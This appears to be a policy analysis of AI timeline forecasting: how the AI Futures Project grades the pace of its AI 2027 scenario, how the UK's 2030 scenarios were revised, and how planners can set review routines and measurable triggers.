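The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by its pace. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the story, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In its simplest form:

> pace = months an advance takes in the scenario ÷ months it takes in reality

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early check by an outside reader, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Progress predicted to take five months from publication had therefore taken six, which is about 83% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events the scenario places 21 months after publication would happen about four months late.

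In February 2026, the authors published grades for their 2025 predictions, finding that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. This figure depends on how they weighted 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Weighting each category equally gave 58 to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors seem right to prefer the lower, less flattering figures, which they chose because they are much less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be.

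A pace can then be used to move the later dates:

> new date = April 2025 + (months into the scenario ÷ pace)

In the story, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about month 21 to month 33. Dividing these figures by 0.65 gives months 32 and 51, or December 2027 to mid-2029. The authors get nearly the same range, then move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

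They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, AI agents did struggle to find users in 2025. But the leading American company was at most two months ahead, whereas OpenBrain's rivals trail it by three to nine months in the story.

By August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the pace was 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%. The rise from 65% doesn't show that AI sped up by that much, because the authors had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the story had predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. They also found a clear miss in the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. There was no sign of this.

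| Check | Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, by an outside reader | About 83% of the predicted pace | Events of January 2027 happen around May 2027 |
| February 2026, by the authors | About 65% | Full coding automation in late 2027, or mid-2028 after adjustment |
| August 2026, by the authors | 70–90% | Automated coder in mid-2027 at 75% |
| November 2026, by the authors, only for how much AI speeds up AI progress | 5 months ahead of the scenario | AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 |

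In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that progress there is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

### Criticisms and replies

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% rested mostly on benchmarks and data centres. The measure most central to the scenario is uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the people who develop it, and its pace was only 17%. A co-author replied that nobody can observe uplift directly and that the low grade mostly reflected a corrected starting point. He explains on the AI Futures Project's site that the team wrote the scenario before METR's trial found that AI tools were slowing experienced developers down. The team later concluded that uplift in late 2025 was roughly at the level it had assumed for early 2025.

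That is a fair explanation of the 17%, but it also shows that the grade was not very informative. Uplift was the measure furthest behind in February, and by November a closely related measure was five months ahead. AI research may have accelerated that much, or at least one of the two estimates may have been badly off.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the *AI 2027* scenario a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, said that AI would need many more practical skills for the scenario to come true, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed both comments from The Guardian in January 2026. The grades partly answer Marcus, since much of what the scenario predicted for 2025 happened, though somewhat late. They don't address Murray's doubts, which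 concern what comes after the fairly ordinary progress described in the graded chapters. *AI 2027* itself predicted that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

Some of the most important claims can't be graded. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that a benchmark score can prove a forecast wrong, but nobody can show whether a model was "aligned" with its developers' intentions until something goes badly wrong.

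Many people also took the year in the title as a firm prediction. When the authors published later dates, Antena 3 ran a headline saying that the end was coming later. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year, and the article suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

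The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 20%, 2029 15% and all later years together 40%. If no single later year reaches 25%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. The defence is therefore sound, though the title made the mistake likely. A subtitle with the median and a range would have helped.

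A vivid story also reaches people who would never read a table of scenarios, but its writers can't control what those people take from it. US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to *AI 2027* when he talked about an AI arms race with China, whereas the scenario's writers want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Who needs to think about the next model

A company deciding on a release needs to know what one particular model can do. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several fields, on a scale that includes "High" and "Critical". On 5 February 2026, it treated a new model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, according to Reuters (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming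 model Astra*, 2026). It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

The step from High to Critical took just under seven months. OpenAI had 25 days between its public warning and the final rating to decide who would get the full cyber abilities. A scenario in which AI is a serious cyber threat by 2030 could be right and still not help with that decision. A forecast in February that the next flagship model had, say, a 30% chance of reaching Critical by autumn would have given the company half a year to prepare its controls.

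Evaluators need to look a model or two ahead because tests take time to build. METR's tasks were already too short to measure Claude Mythos Preview properly in March 2026, and METR didn't publish results from a longer set until November. Waiting for public releases makes the problem worse. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR saw those models' results only because Anthropic gave METR's researchers access.

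Incident responders work on an even shorter horizon. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, they have to find out which model the agents ran on, what tools it had and whether other companies are using it. They can also use the order of releases to set deadlines. Open-weight models have recently been six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If this holds, anyone might be able to download a model with Astra's cyber abilities by March or April 2027. A hospital could aim to replace its most vulnerable software before then, ideally well before, since the lag could be shorter.

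All these users have to update their timelines often because the leading model changes every couple of months. The updates are worth the work when each one informs a decision that somebody is about to make.

### The objection that 2030 is too late

The more serious reason to use a short timeline is that governments may have only a brief period in which to influence the result. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a description of 2030 may leave that period out.

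Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Croxton (2026) brought these views to military readers in the Defense One article *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

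If the team is right about white-collar work, all five of the UK government's scenarios could be too slow. Even in Take-Off, AI doesn't start to overtake experts until 2029.

A target year of 2030 can also make a late policy seem timely. Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law that lets inspectors into AI companies. If it starts in November 2026, the inspectors can begin in May 2028. That is more than a year and a half before 2030, but five months too late if AI takes over AI research in December 2027.

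Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI comes within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend would have to happen far faster or "may be overtaken by events entirely".

### Reasons to doubt the early dates

The forecasts for 2027 have changed a lot in a short time. In January 2026, news reports said the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence around 2034. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. The team's different methods of extending the new data still give dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. A government that rebuilt its plans after each update would have changed direction more than once within a year.

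The new evidence could also overstate the change. According to Infobae, METR says that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to normal. METR adds that the effect could also be stronger than it estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know by how much, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

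Many forecasters expect slower progress. Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI at 2050. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the early dates seriously, worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. But those who expected less have underestimated progress this autumn. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

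Politics could also delay AI development. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the leading companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him, but President Trump and the head of Nvidia have not. If the companies slowed down, a timeline that assumed no slowdown would soon be wrong, while a description of what AI can do relative to people would stay accurate for longer.

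None of this makes 2027 safe to ignore, since even a small chance of automated AI research that year is worth preparing for.

### Choosing between them

Planners can test whether they need a model-by-model timeline by replacing the model's name in the claim a decision depends on with "the best AI available that year" and checking whether they could still make the decision. OpenAI couldn't have decided about Astra this way, so it needed a model-by-model timeline. The health ministry could still plan its student places, and a list of coming models would only distract it. As a rule, planners should use a model-by-model timeline if the decision depends on a particular model and takes effect within about a year. If the decision takes longer to take effect and would be the same whichever company built the AI, they should describe outcomes at a date set by the lead time.

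They should run both if the decision takes longer than a year but a sudden change before then would make it useless or too late. By the earlier break-even calculation, if a short timeline costs £100,000 and an early warning would save £5 million, the timeline is worth paying for when the chance that it gives a warning in time is above 2%, which is a low threshold for a national government.

The two exercises should share at least one event. The labour ministry, for example, could use a short timeline to estimate when AI will be able to do most remote work, and the 2030 scenarios to work out what happens to jobs afterwards. If the estimate moves from 2029 to 2027, the ministry can keep most of its description of the labour market, but it has to bring the retraining programme forward by two years.

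## Reviewing and replacing an exercise as AI advances

The UK government has replaced one set of scenarios for 2030 with another. Planners can compare the two editions to get a rough idea of which parts of an exercise remain useful after a few years of fast AI progress. This is only one case, and the office that wrote the scenarios also decided what to keep.

### When the first UK edition was made

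The Government Office for Science dates its first edition in two ways. In the foreword to the second edition, it says it developed the scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, but in an annex on changes since April 2025, it compares the new scenarios with those of a "Jan. 2024 report".

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) has January 2024 on its cover, but the web version of the same document is dated 28 April 2025, when it was published. GO-Science prepared the scenarios quickly for the AI safety summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. The evidence is from that autumn, and the document describes the most advanced AI "as of October 2023".

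From January 2024 to the end of 2030 is 84 months, and almost 16 of them had passed by the time of publication:

> share of the horizon used up = months until publication ÷ months until the end of the target year = 16 ÷ 84 = 19%

The first edition came out 18 months after the summit, or 24% of the way through the 74 months between the summit and the start of 2030. The second edition followed less than 14 months later, on 15 June 2026, so the scenarios spent longer waiting for publication than they did as the current public version. Some of the underlying evidence was available sooner, because GO-Science also used it for a paper on AI risks in October 2023.

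The delay hurt the near-term parts of the scenarios most. Each scenario listed "key turning points in 2025", but a third of that year was over when readers first saw them. In one scenario, a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, and open-source developers respond by building systems that need less computing power. By April 2025, DeepSeek had released a model that cost far less to train than its Western competitors. The scenario could have warned officials about cheap open models if they had read it in early 2024.

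The office was much quicker the second time. Its newest sources include company data updated on 28 April 2026, seven weeks before publication.

### What lasted and what didn't

The Government Office for Science kept all five of the original critical uncertainties and added a sixth by making labour displacement a separate one. Its only other changes were to rename several uncertainties and to move limits on computing power and data from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability.

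The office also kept some broad expectations from the first edition. In 2026, it still expected AI to keep improving over the next few years and a few companies to stay at or near the front.

But it rewrote all the evidence and every scenario, and some of the changes would matter a great deal to a ministry. Both editions have a scenario in which AI puts many people out of work. In the first edition's, AI Disrupts the Workforce, specialised AI, including robots and self-driving vehicles, causes the job losses, and the worst-affected fields include IT, accounting, taxis and freight. In its successor, Transformation Economy, general-purpose AI replaces people whose work can be done remotely, while jobs that involve a lot of physical work are comparatively safe. A labour ministry that had used the first edition to plan retraining for taxi drivers would now have to consider whether office workers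 needed it more.

The office also moved an outcome it had once considered unlikely into one of its main scenarios. The first edition's "wildcards" were radical outcomes that GO-Science thought possible but not likely by 2030. In one, AI replaces many jobs and governments worry about depending on technology companies. Much of this happens in the Transformation Economy scenario, where two American companies develop the leading systems and the UK has lost some of its strategic autonomy.

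Some of the changes were corrections that the office could have made through a careful review in 2024, without any news about AI. It merged the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI into another because the two overlapped. It added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities, having deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario the first time. It also raised the adoption score in the scenario about job losses from 3 to 5, because AI could displace that many workers only if many firms used it, which was already true in 2023.

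### Why the scores aren't comparable

Four of the 2026 scenarios have a clear predecessor. Their scores changed as follows:

| First edition → second edition | Capability | Access | Safety or security | Use or adoption | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI Wild West → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
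| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

Ten of the 20 scores changed. The office's list of changes includes only six of them, and it gives the new access score for Slow Burn as 2, although the scenario itself has a 3.

The same score can represent very different worlds, because GO-Science set the ends of the scale according to what it considered plausible at the time. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both have a capability score of 1. The low end of the first scale was AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight. In Slow Burn, however, AI writes nearly all code and does well-defined tasks about as well as a competent assistant.

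The office sets its scores by judgment, but if it calculated them, the formula would look something like this:

> score = 1 + 4 × (outcome − lowest plausible outcome) ÷ (highest plausible outcome − lowest plausible outcome)

Suppose that experts in 2023 expected between 20% and 80% of firms to use AI in 2030, and that by 2026 they expected between 40% and 90%. If a scale from 1 to 5 spans each range, a scenario in which half of firms use AI would score 3 on the 2023 scale but 1.8 on the 2026 scale.

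The categories also changed. Misuse of AI moved from the uncertainty about how people use AI in the first edition to security in the second. This move alone could explain some of the changes in those two columns.

A team that wants to compare editions can rescore its old scenarios on the new scale. It could also tie each score to a fixed description, such as "AI completes most month-long projects without help". With a fixed scale, though, AI may improve so much that every scenario scores near the top.

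### Three review routines

The UK has so far updated its scenarios by rewriting them in full, about two and a half years after the first team finished. A full rewrite can correct the structure of an exercise, including its categories and any missing or overlapping scenarios. It also takes a lot of work. The second edition required new research, workshops and peer review, and departments that tested their policies against the old scenarios may have to repeat the tests. Important events can also go unrecorded for a long time between editions. DeepSeek's January 2025 release didn't enter the official scenarios until 17 months later.

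The *International AI Safety Report* combines yearly editions with shorter updates, which let its experts report new findings without revising the rest of the report. But some of the experts have to stay available all year, and readers have to work out which parts of the main report still hold. A scenario team that copied this routine would also have to decide what each finding meant for its scenarios, because the report assesses evidence rather than describing possible futures.

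Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, with methods that can detect sudden jumps as well as trends. They compare this approach to quantitative finance.

The AI Futures Project comes closer to that pace. In April 2026, Kokotajlo announced a tentative plan for quarterly updates, and more updates followed in August and November. The team could publish the April update while working mainly on its next scenario because it revised a few forecasts and did not change the story of *AI 2027*. Its forecasts for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved earlier by about a year and a half, much like those for the automated coder.

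Kokotajlo also listed the reasons for the changes, which included new evidence, such as results for Claude Opus 4.6, and changes of method, such as switching to a newer version of METR's measure. Listing the reasons is a good habit for any team, since readers can otherwise mistake a change of method for a change in AI. The disadvantage of updating so often is that the dates keep moving. The updates also mostly concern AI's abilities, so they would be unlikely to reveal a mistake about employment.

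| Routine | Interval | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite (UK scenarios) | About two and a half years | Wrong categories, missing or overlapping scenarios | Events between editions | Research and workshops, and repeated policy tests |
| Annual edition with updates (*International AI Safety Report*) | A year or less | New evidence about abilities and risks | What the evidence means for a particular policy | Experts available all year, several documents to read together |
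| Revised forecasts (AI Futures Project) | Three to four months | Changes in the speed of progress | Mistakes about effects on society | Dates that keep moving |

A ministry can combine these routines by checking a page of figures every quarter and rewriting its scenarios only when the figures justify it. It should agree in advance on what would justify a rewrite, because officials who have just finished a plan will be tempted to explain away evidence against it.

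### Have the two RAND triggers been met?

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers. The first is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the second is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. By late 2026, the first has arguably happened, but the second probably hasn't.

The evidence for the first trigger includes Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which the Government Office for Science cites. In April 2026, *MirrorCode* presented evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The trigger requires only that AI "demonstrate the capacity", so a few successes could be enough to meet it.

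If the trigger means that AI usually succeeds at such projects, the evidence that it has been met is much weaker. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a 50% task horizon of about one working week, and in October OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of the company's own research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It still seems sensible to treat the trigger as met, because it only requires a review of old assumptions, which takes little effort.

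The best figure for the second trigger comes from Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is not directly comparable to the trigger's 50% because the two percentages measure different things.

Anthropic's figure covers one company, while the trigger concerns AI research in general. The figure also counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. A project that a person leads but Claude mostly carries out might be substantially automated without counting as led by Claude, so the share that matters for the trigger could be higher than 26%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't easily check the result. The trigger also doesn't specify whether 50% refers to tasks, working hours or spending.

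The choice of measure can determine when a trigger fires. The Government Office for Science cites a 2025 analysis in which Anthropic classed 79% of conversations with its coding tool, Claude Code, as automation rather than help for a person doing the work. A trigger based on that number would have fired in 2025, long before AI led a large share of anyone's research.

Even an exact share wouldn't show how much faster research was going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, then:

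> speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

At 50%, research would go twice as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimate, based on METR's findings in October, that the actual speed-up at Anthropic is about 1.7 times. Both figures could be right, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and its share may have grown since August. But a planner who mainly cares about the speed of progress should use a trigger based on speed.

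Governments depend on AI companies for data on how much of the companies' research is automated. Sarma and colleagues want companies to track this in a standard format, but note that a company may not want to share its figures unless others do too, for fear of competitors and regulators. They suggest voluntary commitments across the industry or agreements arranged by governments.

### How to write a trigger

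Claude's share at Anthropic rose by roughly four percentage points a month between February and August. At that rate, it would pass 50% around February 2027. A straight line through two points is a poor forecast, but it shows why the review date matters. A ministry that reviewed the figure every January would look about a month too early and notice the change almost a year late.

A useful trigger needs a source, a threshold, a date for checking and a named response. "Act if AI starts replacing office workers" has none of these. The labour ministry could write something like this, with invented numbers:

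| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The statistics office's quarterly figures for experienced staff in ten fixed office occupations |
| Threshold | Employment at least 3% lower than a year earlier in four or more of the ten |
| Date for checking | The chief economist checks on 15 February, May, August and November |
| Response | Within 30 days, the employment minister decides whether to open the retraining programme |
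| If the source disappears | The chief economist proposes a replacement before the next check |

The response is the easiest part to leave vague. A promise to "monitor the situation more closely" commits nobody to anything. The minister in the example, by contrast, has to decide by a certain date whether to open the programme, and may still decide against it.

The threshold also has to leave enough time to respond:

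> warning needed = delay in the data + time between checks + time to respond

Suppose the figures come out two months late, the ministry checks them every three months, and the programme takes six months to open. The ministry then needs up to 11 months of warning. If most job losses would follow within six months of the first decline, this trigger would be too late. The ministry would need an earlier sign, such as the cost of AI relative to wages, or a programme that can open faster.

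A ministry should also decide how many false alarms it can tolerate. Suppose random error pushes a figure past its threshold in 10% of checks, and the errors are independent. With four checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Requiring two such results in a row would cut this to about 3%, but would delay a real alarm by three months. The ministry can put up with a false alarm that leads to an afternoon's discussion, but probably not one that leads to an emergency law.

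Both RAND triggers are for faster progress, so planners also need one for a slowdown. For example, they could reconsider their fast scenarios if the longest task horizon METR measures hasn't doubled in 12 months. With recent doubling times of four to seven months, it should have doubled at least once. But they would first need to check that METR's tasks were still long enough to measure the best models, which wasn't the case in spring 2026.

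### Signs that an exercise has expired

A planner can find other signs of age by rereading the exercise:

- AI has already passed the level described for the target year. The lowest capability in the first UK edition was a system that only responds when someone calls on it. By 2026, AI agents were carrying out long tasks on their own, so that outcome for 2030 was no longer plausible.
- An event with a date hasn't happened, and the rest of the story depends on it.
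- Two scenarios now lead to the same policy choices.
- The time left is shorter than the decision's lead time. At the end of 2026, a 2030 scenario covers four more years, too few for the data centre that needs six years before it can run at full power.
- Users keep having to make the same repair, such as extending the scenarios past their target year.
- Nobody publishes one of the main figures any more, or its definition has changed.

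A new leading model isn't on the list, because an exercise about outcomes should survive many of those.

By these signs, the UK's June 2026 edition hasn't expired for decisions that take effect before 2030. AI doesn't yet seem to have passed the level described in Slow Burn. But the dates in the faster scenarios need to be reviewed. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both place the decisive change in AI's abilities in 2029, while the AI Futures Project now thinks a comparable change could come in 2027. The Government Office for Science could publish a short supplement that moves this change to 2027 in both scenarios and describes how 2030 would then differ. The other three scenarios could wait for the next full edition.
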